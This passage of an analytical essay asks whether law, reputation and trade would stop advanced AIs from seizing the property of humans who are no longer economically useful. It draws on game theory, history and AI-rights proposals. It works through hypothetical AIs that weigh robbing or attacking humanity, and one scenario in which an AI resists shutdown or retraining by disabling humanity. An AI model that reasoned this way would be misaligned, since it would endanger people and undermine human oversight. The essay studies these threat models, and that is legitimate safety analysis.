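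The balance of power protects Ada only when her removal would unsettle the others, so it offers humans little protection in Assadi's scenario. People with almost no power add almost nothing to either side of a balance between AIs, so the AIs could remove them without changing the balance much. A near-tie would be an exception, but one would probably not last long because AIs keep improving.

Assadi relies instead on his view that a seizure would change what other AIs expect to happen to them, even if it left everyone's strength unchanged. The warlords learn nothing from what happens to Ada, because they know one another's strength and work out in advance what everyone will do. People who could not defend themselves at all would depend entirely on the AIs' expectations.

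### When thieves can share out power

Power in the warlord model is fixed, so Ben can't make himself safer by taking Ada's soldiers. AIs' power, though, might consist largely of things that can change hands, such as chips, factories and power stations. A strong AI could then reassure an accomplice by giving it a larger share of the loot.

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, modelled a world without law in which any group can rob any less powerful group, at no cost and with no chance of failure. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the rule formally. Write x for the present division of wealth and y for a new one. The gainers, W, can replace x with y if they have more power than the losers, L, under the present division:

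π(W, x) > π(L, x),

where π measures a group's power. Anyone who would neither gain nor lose stays out of it.

The strong can take property without fighting. Rowat and Kerber's examples are merchant ships that surrender to pirates and opponents of a new government who pay their taxes because they know its supporters are stronger. The model therefore covers expropriation by law as well as by force.

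In the simplest version, a group's power is its total wealth. Suppose Cleo owns half of everything and Ada and Ben own a quarter each. Cleo is richer than Ada and could rob her if Ben did nothing. But Cleo would then have three quarters of all wealth and could rob Ben as well. Ben can see this, so he treats an attack on Ada as an attack on himself. Together he and Ada have as much as Cleo, which is enough to stop her. This reasoning is very close to the precedent argument, and it works even if nobody cares about anyone else.

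Jordan uses the stable set to identify which divisions will last. No division in the set can replace another, and every division outside the set can be replaced by one inside it. Jordan proved that owners who look ahead would produce this set if they agree about where each theft would eventually lead.

When wealth is power and there are three owners, only three kinds of division pass the test:

- one owner has everything;
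- two owners have half each;
- one owner has half and the others have a quarter each.

Suppose Cleo has 50 per cent, Ben has 48 and Ada has 2. If Ben takes Ada's 2 per cent, he and Cleo will be exactly equal. Cleo has no reason to help Ada, because Ben will still be just too weak to threaten her.

Three fairly equal owners do no better. If Cleo has 40 per cent, Ben 35 and Ada 25, Cleo and Ben can rob Ada and split her share so that each ends up with half. Ben gets 15 of her 25 points and Cleo gets 10. They could do the same in the example of the warlords with 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 soldiers if soldiers could change sides. In that example, Ben protected Ada only because he couldn't catch up with Cleo.

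Safety that depends on an exact tie is fragile. If Cleo's half grew slightly faster than Ben's, she could take everything. But wealth doesn't grow in Jordan's model, and an AI might accept a small risk of that kind in return for a large immediate gain.

The weak fare badly in the model because a robber loses nothing by robbing them. If taking Ada's 2 per cent made Ben lose 5 per cent of what he had, he would lose more than he gained and wouldn't bother. Small holdings are again safer than large ones, this time because they may not be worth the trouble of stealing.

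Jordan also proved that a stable set contains only finitely many of the infinite possible divisions of wealth, so hardly any of them will last. His follow-up, *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), says the balance of power is "typically too delicate" to support every efficient division of resources, but shows that a broader definition of stability can often support them all.

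That paper also considers owners who could gain by handing resources to somebody more productive. Suppose humans own a power station that an AI could run twice as well. They could give it to the AI in return for a pension, and both sides would be richer. But if they would also lose the power to make the AI pay, they will refuse the trade despite the gains, and the station will go on running badly.

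### Slippery slopes

A party that is strong today may worry less about an immediate counterattack than about who will make the next decision. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies this worry, with absolute monarchy as one of its examples.

Under absolute monarchy, the king's circle and the middle class would both prefer a constitution that gave the middle class power. But the middle class would like full democracy best, and would introduce it once in power. The king's circle would like full democracy least, so if it cares enough about the future, it will refuse the constitution even though both sides would prefer it to absolute monarchy.

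For an AI, a world in which everyone's property is safe corresponds to the absolute monarchy. A world in which AIs have divided up the humans' property corresponds to the constitutional one. It is slightly better for the AI, but perhaps only a step towards something worse. How much this matters to the AI depends on how soon that worse outcome would come.

Extending the earlier calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose a risk-neutral AI values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. Its property is safe if it leaves humans alone, but if it robs them, a stronger AI will certainly take everything it has at some later date. If humans own 2 per cent of all wealth, this threat deters the AI as long as the seizure is less than about 76 years away. The limit falls to about 45 years if humans own 10 per cent, and to less than 14 if they own half.

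If robbing humans brought only a one in ten chance of the later seizure, the limit for humans who owned 2 per cent would fall to about 31 years. The threat would no longer protect humans with 10 per cent or more, however soon the seizure might come.

The timing probably favours Assadi, since better models now come out every few months and an AI's successors would arrive soon. The other step is harder to establish. In the monarchy, the constitution gives power to people who want democracy, so it is easy to see why one change leads to the other. Taking property from powerless humans wouldn't obviously put any new group in charge, and the successors would have the same abilities and desires whether or not humans still owned anything.

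Fear of a slippery slope also protects bad arrangements. Acemoglu and his co-authors concluded that societies often resist improvements because of the changes that might follow. Suppose AIs had taken everything from humans and settled into a stable system in which only AIs can own things. Some might later see an advantage in giving part of it back, perhaps because an upgrade had made humans useful again. They might still refuse, for fear of reopening the question of who owned the rest.

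### Uncertain power and cautious owners

In an online argument about whether people could live off their savings in an AI economy, one participant suggested that AIs would vote for land taxes so high that humans died out. Another replied that others could then do the same to those AIs. He claimed that firm property rights are an equilibrium among many players when shifts in power are uncertain, if the players are risk-averse or can gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The first participant asked how risk-averse they would have to be, and how large the gains.

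A simple example shows why the claim needs its conditions. Suppose two owners have one unit of wealth each, and each is equally likely to be the stronger next year. If they respect property, each keeps one unit. If they don't, the stronger takes both, so each can still expect one unit on average. Risk-neutral owners are therefore indifferent, while risk-averse owners prefer to have property respected because it gives them the same average without the gamble. If insecurity would also make both owners produce less, even risk-neutral owners prefer to have property respected.

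So the claim correctly explains why owners would want property rights before they know who will be stronger. Once the toss has decided that, though, the winner would rather take both units. It will keep to the rule only if it expects more tosses and thinks breaking the rule now would hurt it later. An AI that expected to lose its lead soon would have more reason to comply than one with a permanent lead.

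Unlike the two owners, humans and AIs can guess which side will be stronger. Suppose AIs own 98 per cent of all wealth and humans own 2. The AIs keep their 98 if there is a rule, but without one they get all 100 if they turn out to be stronger and nothing if they don't. Risk-neutral AIs would want the rule only if they saw more than a 2 per cent chance of ending up weaker than humans, and in Assadi's scenario they would not. An AI might well expect to end up weaker than other AIs, but that gives it a reason to want a rule among AIs, which would not have to cover humans.

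Uncertainty about power can also make the strong more aggressive. In *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin considered societies in which radical groups might seize power at random. They found that under some conditions this danger leads those in power to repress less radical groups too, and that repression can encourage more repression. An AI that feared its successors might likewise try to weaken them early, or take as much as it could from humans to be stronger when its successors arrived. It would have a reason to support rules that protect the weak if nobody could influence the shift in power, but it might prefer to prevent the shift if it could.

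Even where the conditions hold, firm property rights are only one possible equilibrium. In a long line of AIs, each stronger than the one before, each might leave its predecessors' property alone as long as every earlier AI had done the same. If the property at stake is small enough, none of them would gain by being the first to steal. But each might instead rob its predecessors regardless of what earlier AIs had done. No AI would then have a reason to hold back, because its successors would rob it anyway. The AIs might also rob humans but spare one another, in which case robbing humans would not put any AI's own property at risk.

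All three patterns could sustain themselves among AIs with the same abilities and the same dislike of risk. Which one held would depend on what the AIs expected of one another, so no answer to the sceptic's questions would settle the matter. Assadi's plan to let AIs own property early is partly an attempt to influence those expectations before any AI is strong enough to test them.

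## When does wanting to be trusted in trade protect the weaker side?

An AI that doubts that its conduct will influence its successors may still care what its present customers think of it. Thomas Hobbes discussed a similar concern in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651, online at Renascence Editions), where he replies to a character called the Foole. The Foole says that there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would serve him better, particularly if doing so would make him so powerful that he need not fear anyone else.

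Hobbes replied with the reputation argument. He said that without a government nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies, who join for the same protection. If a man openly thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him, only people who misjudge him will take him in. He may get away with it, but he can't sensibly rely on other people's mistakes. When Hobbes discussed rebels who seize a throne, he added the precedent argument that a successful rebel teaches others to do the same.

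Human owners would have trouble relying on this reply. Hobbes assumes that nobody is strong enough to do without allies, which might not be true of a dominant AI. He is also writing about broken agreements. He thinks that where no power exists to enforce property, there is no property and everyone has a right to everything. An AI that had never agreed to respect human property claims would break no promise by ignoring them, and its allies could still trust its word.

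An AI that had signed contracts with humans for years would find it harder to justify breaking them. Hobbes rejects the excuse that promises to some people, such as heretics, need not be kept. He says that if a person's fault is bad enough to release us from an agreement, it should have stopped us from making the agreement. By that reasoning, an AI that could foresee human obsolescence when it signed a contract could not later break the contract on the grounds that humans had become obsolete.

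### What lost trade is worth

Suppose an AI can seize human property worth G. If it does, it will lose trade that would have earned it v a year for ever, starting next year. At an annual interest rate of r, that lost income is worth v/r today, because a deposit of v/r would pay v in interest every year. The AI therefore gains from seizure if

G > v / r.

Suppose the humans' property is worth 100 to an AI, trade with them earns it 1 a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. All future trade is then worth 1/0.05, or 20, today, so the AI gains 80 by seizing the property, even if it loses the trade.

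Now suppose that the AI also earns 50 a year by trading with other AIs, which is worth 1,000 at the same interest rate. If the theft drives away a tenth of that trade, the loss cancels the whole gain. Because the AI has lost its human customers as well, a loss of 8 per cent is already enough. In symbols, the AI gains from seizure if

G > (v_h + s·v_o) / r,

where v_h is what it earns each year from humans, v_o is what it earns from everyone else, and s is the share of v_o that it loses. The humans in this example can do only 20 worth of damage by refusing to trade. The observers can do up to 1,000, so nearly all the protection comes from them.

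The protection also depends on how long observers remember. If all of them stopped trading with the AI, a two-year boycott would be enough to deter it. If only a tenth of the trade went elsewhere, the boycott would have to last about 33 years.

A high interest rate weakens the deterrent because it makes future trade less valuable. At 50 per cent, which might be possible if AIs made the economy grow extremely fast, the trade with other AIs would be worth only 100, and the theft would be a mistake only if the AI lost more than 98 per cent of that trade. But in a fast-growing economy, trade would probably grow too. Trade that grows at a rate g, lower than r, is worth v/(r − g). At an interest rate of 5 per cent, trade with humans that grew by 4 per cent a year would be worth 100 instead of 20, as much as the property itself. If that trade shrank by 5 per cent a year, as it might while humans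 became obsolete, it would be worth only 10.

### What observers have to do

Observers have to see the seizure, take it as evidence of how the AI would treat them, and find it worthwhile to respond. If any step fails, the AI keeps its trade. Suppose half of the AI's trade is with partners who learn what it did. Half of those think they could be next, and half of the worried ones leave. The AI loses an eighth of its trade, which is still enough to deter it in the example above. If partners who find out account for only a quarter of its trade, it loses about 6 per cent and gains more from the seizure than it loses.

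Observers would probably notice if AIs changed the law to take everyone's land. They might miss smaller thefts, or be unable to tell them from ordinary disputes about who owed what. Salib told Filan that reputation works best in small, tight communities, where the same people deal with one another repeatedly. He cited *Order Without Law*, the law professor Robert Ellickson's book about neighbours who settle disputes informally. Salib and Goldstein expect an economy of advanced AIs to be larger and more impersonal than today's, so they think it will need formal law as well.

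Even observers who see an AI steal may decide that it robs only the helpless, or only humans, and keep trading with it.

If the thief is the cheapest supplier, a trading partner that responds to the theft by going elsewhere pays more. But a worried partner can ask for a deposit instead of boycotting the thief, much as a worried worker can ask for higher wages instead of striking. A deposit may cost the thief less than a boycott would.

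The response also has to hurt whoever decides on the seizure. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition in Portugal, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything its victims owned. Foreign merchants could not recover money they had lent to someone in the Inquisition's prisons, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese. The country lost trade, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition, which could carry on and used the money it took to find more victims.

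### How trade might prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) puts more weight on trade with humans themselves. They write about AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which would run a real risk by attacking humans. The AIs' goals also differ at least partly from their owners' goals.

They first describe what they expect under present law, where AIs are property. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Each cell of the table lists the AIs' payoff first.

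| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides would be better off ignoring each other than attacking each other. But if humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and humans are in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides end up with 1,000.

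In the scenario behind the numbers, an AI company wants all of its AI's working time. An AI that spends some of that time on its own goals is a faulty product, so the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI expects this and has reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, so disabling all of humanity is safer for the AI than attacking one chief executive and waiting for the response. Threatening the AI with a fine or prison won't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

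A right not to be shut down may not be enough to protect AIs. Salib and Goldstein consider a law under which humans may still make AIs work but must treat them less badly, which gives working AIs 1,500 and their human owners 3,500. The AIs then prefer to obey, since fighting would bring them only 1,000. But if an attack on a party that does not fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with the AIs they put to work. The AIs would want at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000, so no such law could satisfy both. AIs would also doubt a promise of better treatment, because the more generous it is, the more humans lose by keeping it.

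Contracts work differently because both sides can gain from them. In the article's example, a buyer and a seller who both keep the contract get 3 each. If neither keeps it, each gets 1. A party that takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing in return gets 5, and its victim gets 0. Without a court, this is another prisoner's dilemma, and nobody trades. Once the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs and ends up with 2. That is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the contract, so both parties keep it.

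An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computer time, and a court could enforce the bargain. But a contract between AIs and humans not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach.

The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take what it earned. And it needs to be able to sue people who damage it or its belongings, or its customers could make threats instead of offers. Salib gave Filan the example of somebody who demands 10,000 iPhones from Apple and says he will burn down its headquarters if he doesn't get them.

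With these rights in place, both sides can trade round after round, earning 3 each time. Either side can still attack in any round, which ends the game and gives the attacker 5,000 if the other side did not attack too. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, so peace yields more than a successful attack.

That calculation values a gain in the last round as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later gains would generally just mean more rounds were needed. That holds only if rounds come quickly enough. With one round a year and interest at 5 per cent, even endless trade is worth only about 60 (3/0.05), far short of 5,000. With one round a day, endless trade is worth about 22,000, and it passes 5,000 after roughly 1,900 rounds. The number of rounds matters less than how much each year's trade is worth compared with what an attacker could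 take.

The assumption that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000, no matter when it attacks, also makes peace look safer than it is. Under this assumption, an AI that traded for 2,000 rounds and then attacked would finish with 5,000, less than the 6,000 it had already earned. A real AI would presumably keep its earnings and add the loot to them.

The article's appendix describes a shorter game in which three rounds of trade earn each side 12 in total and a one-sided attack is worth 10, so both sides trade to the end. But an AI that kept the 8 it had earned in two rounds and attacked in the third would have 18 rather than 12. Past trade would give it no reason to hold back. To prevent an attack, future trade would have to be worth more than the loot at every point, and the loot would grow as trade made humans richer.

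Salib and Goldstein point out that peace isn't guaranteed even with their own numbers. If either side expects an attack, it should attack too, since fighting brings 1,000 rather than the nothing it would get if caught off guard. They want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could take all the value of the AIs' work. Giving up some of that value would show the AIs that humans meant to trade.

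They also cite evidence that trade and peace go together. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that people are gentler with those they profit from, but they don't show how a much stronger party behaves once the other side has nothing left to sell.

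Salib and Goldstein's game has only two players, humans and AIs, so no third party is watching. It includes v_h from the earlier formula but leaves out v_o. They think this may be realistic for the first AI with human-level ability, whose copies could all share one goal and act together. If so, the AI would have only its trade with humans to lose.

### When human work is worth nothing

In that case, much depends on whether AIs still want to buy from humans. AIs might want land or computers at first, but this trade would end once they had bought what they could use. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights will keep humans safe in the long run only if human work remains valuable to AIs.

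One argument, based on comparative advantage, is that AIs could gain from trading with people even if AIs are better at every job. For example, a tax lawyer might bill $1,000 an hour and be able to do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would lose her $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers because the chips needed to control maintenance robots would be more useful for other work.

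The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people use up. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do better to run the maintenance robots itself. Salib and Goldstein admit that it would also have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Filan added that although comparative advantage implies humans will have something to sell, the price might not be enough to live on. He also said that an AI might find it so hard to explain a job to a human that it would rather do the job itself. Salib agreed that both could happen and said he would like to know much more about how likely they were.

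The prospect of human work becoming worthless could lead to conflict before it happened. Salib said that if both sides could see a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably expect a fight then and so start one now. His scheme needs both sides to believe that trade might go on indefinitely. Filan asked whether it would therefore be better not to investigate how long trade will last. Salib thought that people should investigate, because the law could then steer the economy towards a future in which trade continued. For example, Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from getting better at certain jobs that humans still do best.

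If trade ended, war might still destroy too much to be worth fighting. In one of the article's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But an AI certain to win would expect 80 per cent, so it would reject any division that left humans with more than 20 per cent. And if AIs controlled the law and could expropriate humans without a war, they might destroy almost nothing, which would leave humans with almost no protection of this kind.

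Salib told Filan that the United States could seize all of Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance. He thinks it refrains because an invasion would cost something and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. But the United States also trades with many other countries, and their reaction would be a reason not to invade even if Guatemala stopped producing anything.

Assadi's argument relies on observers of this kind, so it doesn't require human labour to be valuable. If humans in the first example had nothing to sell, the AI would have to lose 10 per cent of its trade with other AIs, instead of 8, before theft became unprofitable. The value of human work therefore makes little difference in that example, provided the other AIs respond.

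### A merchant the ruler can afford to lose

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast, examines how medieval merchants protected themselves from rulers who cheated them. A ruler could safely cheat a merchant whose trade brought him little revenue, so merchants had to organise collective boycotts of any ruler who cheated one of them.

Suppose a hundred merchants use a port and together pay its ruler 500 a year in tolls. The port is so busy that if one merchant stopped coming, the ruler would lose only 1 a year. At 5 per cent interest, that merchant's future business is worth 20 to the ruler, so if the merchant arrives with a cargo worth 30, the ruler gains by seizing it. But if all hundred merchants responded by staying away for even one year, the ruler would lose 500, so robbing the merchant would be a serious mistake even though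 his own business is still worth only 20.

As in a strike, each merchant would be tempted not to join in, so the merchants need an organisation, such as a guild, that can tell everyone when to stay away and punish those who don't.

Humans who could no longer work would be in a weaker position than the hundredth merchant, because they would produce nothing to trade. While they still owned most of the world's land and data centres, they could perhaps form a guild of their own and refuse to lease anything to an AI that had robbed one of them. This might stop an occasional theft. It wouldn't stop AIs strong enough to take all the land and data centres at once, because the owners couldn't move their property out of reach the way a merchant can keep his next cargo at home.

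After that, other AIs would have to carry out the boycott, and the comparison with merchants fails. Merchants in a guild were protecting themselves, since any of them might be the next to lose a cargo. AIs would be giving up profitable trade to protect human owners who were not members of their group and could do nothing for them in return. They would have reason to do this only if they feared that their own property would be taken next.

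### A borrower who can save elsewhere

A government that borrows abroad is like a strong AI in that its creditors may find it hard to make it pay. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions, a government's wish to keep a good reputation so that it can borrow again is not enough to make it repay. Lenders to small countries also need direct sanctions that they can use against a country that defaults.

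The reason is that a defaulter can save instead of borrowing. Take a country whose harvests are alternately good and bad. In each bad year it borrows 100 from abroad, and in each good year it repays 105. One good year it refuses to repay, and nobody will ever lend to it again. It puts about 95 of the 105 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent interest, which gives it 100 to spend in the next bad year, and keeps the other 10. It can do the same in every later good year, so it is better off than when it repaid, even though the lenders have carried out their threat.

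The country pays in advance, so it only needs to trust the bank and no longer needs anyone to trust it. An AI that had robbed humans could also pay in advance, so it would lose only the deals that required someone to rely on its word. It could still buy electricity or chips if it paid first. Distrust would hurt it much more if other AIs also refused to protect its savings, because it would then have to guard all its property alone.

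This comparison is misleading in one way. Lenders who expect a government to default can refuse to lend and lose nothing, but human owners' property would already be within the AIs' reach. The owners would have had to protect themselves much earlier, for example by refusing to put AIs in charge of the courts and registries that decide who owns what.

Cole and Kehoe (1997) reached a more hopeful result in *Models of Sovereign Debt*. They argued that in the standard models, a default damages a government's reputation only as a borrower. In their own model, a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in its others too, and the fear of this can support large amounts of debt. A government might therefore pay its bondholders to keep partners who never lent it money.

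Humans with nothing to sell would also need distrust to spread in this way, so that AIs that had lost nothing would distrust an AI that had taken human property. Cole and Kehoe assume that distrust spreads. Among AIs, it would spread only if they thought that an AI's betrayal of humans was evidence of how it would treat other AIs.

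## Could AIs keep property rules among themselves and leave humans out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't decide that he was a thief. Similarly, they argue, an AI could take everything humans own and still deal honestly with other AIs, and those AIs would have no reason to think less of it.

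Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs agreeing on who owns what. Each promises to leave the other's things alone unless both want to trade. Neither has any reason to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares think all AIs would much prefer this agreement to a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates own nearly everything.

But nobody ever believed that hens owned their eggs, whereas the AIs in Assadi's scenario have spent decades paying rent to humans, buying land from them and meeting them in court. A closer comparison is a man who has bought eggs from a neighbour for twenty years and then takes some without paying. His other suppliers would want to know why. They might be reassured if he said he robbed only foreigners and none of them was foreign. AIs could always give one another a similar explanation, because no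 AI is human.

### A city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a city whose founders put real mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey them. Mice also own most of the property, and everyone has to use it for their benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power, and that the law would change until mice no longer owned most of the city. They think the arrangement is too strange to last, but don't claim to know when or how it would end.

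The claim about the mice is probably right, but the example combines ruling with owning. Assadi's argument requires only that humans keep what they own, not that they govern AIs. A city might stop taking orders from its mice and still leave them their property. It would also gain much less by robbing mice that owned 2 per cent of the property than mice that owned most of it.

Helpless owners might keep their property if those with power over them cared about them. Suppose babies owned most of the city. They would govern it no better than the mice, and no adult expects to become a baby again, but the adults might well leave the babies' property alone because parents love their children and want to be able to pass things on to them. Humans in Assadi's scenario can't count on AIs to care about them in that way.

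### Hume's harmless creatures

David Hume discussed a similar case in the section on justice in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among us that was too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice wouldn't bind us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. In his view, people have property rules because the rules are useful among rough equals, and they would be useless here because we could ignore them without any trouble.

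*Hume on Resentment* notes that such creatures could still obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their position. But they would have no part in the conventions that create rights, and wouldn't benefit from them. Humans who could neither work nor fight would be in much the same position among AIs.

Hume considers only the trouble that the creatures could cause. Assadi expects trouble from other AIs that fear for their own property. Nobody in Hume's example has that fear, because every human is born stronger than the creatures and stays stronger. If people turned into these creatures at sixty, thirty-year-olds would already want a rule that protected the creatures.

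The strong may also behave this way towards people who are not nearly so helpless. Hume added that Europeans had been tempted by their superiority to imagine themselves in this position towards American Indians, and had then abandoned justice and even humanity.

### Robbing everyone and robbing outsiders

In an online debate about AI risk, one participant argued that AIs would probably keep a property system open to everyone, because such systems work better with more users, as Bitcoin does. They accepted that a system that treated humans like farm animals could also last, but thought AIs would find it very hard to get there in small steps from the present one.

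Another participant replied that groups often bend property rules in their own favour. If everyone may rob everyone, nearly everybody loses, because people lose more by having to guard their things than they gain by stealing. But if members of one group may rob only outsiders, they can keep good rules among themselves and profit from the theft. The group needs enough force to do this and a clear marker of membership, so that its members don't turn on one another. To this participant, being an AI seemed to be such a marker.

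The first participant answered that people don't choose sides simply by similarity. White Germans fought white Englishmen, who were barely different from them, and each side looked for allies among distant foreigners.

That is a fair warning against assuming that AIs would all take the same side. But the distant foreigners were useful allies because they had soldiers and ships. An AI at war with another AI might want human allies if they controlled power stations or armies. It would have little reason to recruit people who controlled nothing, and AIs at peace could divide up those people's property without choosing sides.

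The first participant also compared AIs to lawyers and accountants, who could in theory write contracts that took everything from everybody else. Instead, they protect their professions from competition and charge more than they otherwise could, which is safer and much easier to organise. Someone else said this would be less comforting if lawyers outnumbered everyone else, thought faster and had military supremacy. Even if the comparison holds, it suggests that AIs would take human property a little at a time rather than leave it alone.

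### Three other rules

Assadi accepts that AIs could settle on a different rule. He writes that his argument works only if they would lose more than they gained by switching. He considers three alternatives: one superintelligent system owns everything, only parties with superhuman skill at coordination can own things, or only AIs can.

He has no way to stop a single system that could take everything by itself, so he argues that one is unlikely to appear. Such a system would probably have to improve its own software extremely fast to get so far ahead. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled this with a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress explodes if r is above 1, because each improvement in the AI speeds up its research enough to bring the next one sooner, and fizzles out if r is below 1. Estimates for other fields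 are usually below 1 where measurements are reliable, as with soybean yields, but between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors.

Assadi thinks r for AI is about as likely as not to have exceeded 1 recently. But developers were also adding chips and data over that period. In a sudden explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce all their own data, so he puts the chance of one at only 5 to 10 per cent.

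AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need to respect property, because they could agree on everything without it. Assadi doubts that AIs would ever coordinate that well. Even perfectly rational parties have trouble bargaining if revealing what they can do would give away an advantage, or if they can't commit to keeping a deal later. He also expects some AIs to coordinate better than others, so a rule that protected only the best coordinators would exclude many AIs, who would have the same reason as humans to oppose it.

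Yudkowsky and Soares think the ability to detect cheating may be a natural dividing line. AIs might make deals by jointly designing an AI that both sides trust, and some minds would be able to spot a design that was going to cheat them. If there is a group of minds with that ability, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it extremely unlikely that humans belong to it. AIs that all had the ability could then exclude humans without excluding one another.

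Language made humans far better at coordinating than any other animal. Filan similarly thought it would be a strange coincidence if no further leaps of that size were possible, since humans are roughly the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation. He had trouble saying what the next leap would be, but suggested running accurate simulations of other people. Assadi said that before starting a business with somebody, he would like to watch a simulation of that person in a thousand situations to see whether they committed fraud. He thought humans could take part too, if they had digital copies of their brains or if somebody trained an AI on enough records of them.

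Further leaps could help Assadi's argument. If an AI that had made one leap beyond humans expected later AIs to make another, it would not want to set a precedent that those left behind lose their property. Filan agreed that "exactly one leap left" seemed about as unlikely as "none left". But there might eventually be a last leap, and no later AI would surpass the AIs that had made it. Assadi's argument would then have to rely on their fear of a strike by weaker AIs.

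### Property for AIs only

A rule that only AIs can own things is harder for Assadi to dismiss, because it leaves no AI out. He again doubts that a war would pit AIs against humans, and adds that wars of extermination are rare. He attributes such wars mostly to irrational ideologies, or to forces that a group built as a deterrent and then used to stay credible. He also sees no sign so far that AIs have a particularly alien culture. Most leading models' values seem to him closer to his own than the average person's are.

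These are reasons to doubt that AIs would try to exterminate humans, but AIs that controlled the law could take human property without a war. They could do this without being hostile to humans, and could let people live on a small allowance afterwards.

Assadi's other reason is the cost of moving from one focal point to another. Suppose an AI has property worth 100, and would have 102 if all AIs switched to an AI-only rule and shared out what humans owned. If it follows one rule while the others follow the other, nobody recognises some of its titles and it ends up with 50. Let p be the chance, in its view, that the others will switch. It should switch too if

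102p + 50(1 − p) > 50p + 100(1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 49 per cent. If humans owned half of everything, so that seizure would double the AI's wealth to 200, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

At present everyone expects everyone else to keep the current property rules, so no AI would want to be the first to abandon them. But a legislature could announce that human property titles would lapse on 1 January, and every AI would then know what the others were going to do on that date. The difficulty of switching therefore protects humans only while AIs have no convenient way to switch together. AIs with political power would have one, even if they had obeyed the law until then.

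### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Assadi compared Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man has none of Amazon's software, lawyers or methods of organising hundreds of thousands of people, and he might not understand them even after ten years of lessons. Yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Filan summed this up as a rule that people get the level of property rights they can understand. The ice cream seller can't take part in Amazon's more elaborate deals, but he keeps his basic rights. Assadi agreed, provided that both sides started out in the same property system.

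The example shows that a large gap in sophistication doesn't have to lead to robbery. But Amazon is also weaker than the government, whose police would arrest anyone who stole the cart. In Assadi's scenario, AIs would eventually do the work of the police too. The ice cream seller also has advantages that obsolete humans would lack. He earns his living, and the judges and everyone at Amazon who might decide to rob him are human, and some of them probably have relatives who run small businesses.

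Amazon also has better ways to profit from the ice cream seller's weakness than stealing his cart. If it wanted to sell ice cream on that beach, it could lobby the council to require a food licence too expensive for the seller. He would still own his cart but could no longer use it there.

### Trading with ants

Filan asked why AIs wouldn't treat humans as humans treat less intelligent animals. Assadi's answer drew partly on Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), which argued that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. Grace estimated that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She thought they could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. We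 can't get this work by force, because stealing from ants would only give us their soil and a few crumbs.

AIs will be able to talk to us, so they could at least offer us deals. Even if AIs found it as hard to explain jobs to humans as Filan fears, Grace expects simple messages to help a lot. For example, if we could tell ants that we would leave honey in the garden once they left the house, both sides would be better off than if we had to kill them.

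The ants would benefit from this trade, but we would be giving them honey to leave a house we never thought was theirs. An AI might similarly pay humans to leave their land without a fight. Humans would receive something, but the AI would compare the price with the cost of removing them, not with the value of the land.

Being able to talk doesn't guarantee fair terms either. A commenter on Grace's argument pointed out that many animals understand people fairly well, and some grasp payment. We still don't trade with them as owners. For example, a film dog gets a biscuit even if its trainer makes millions.

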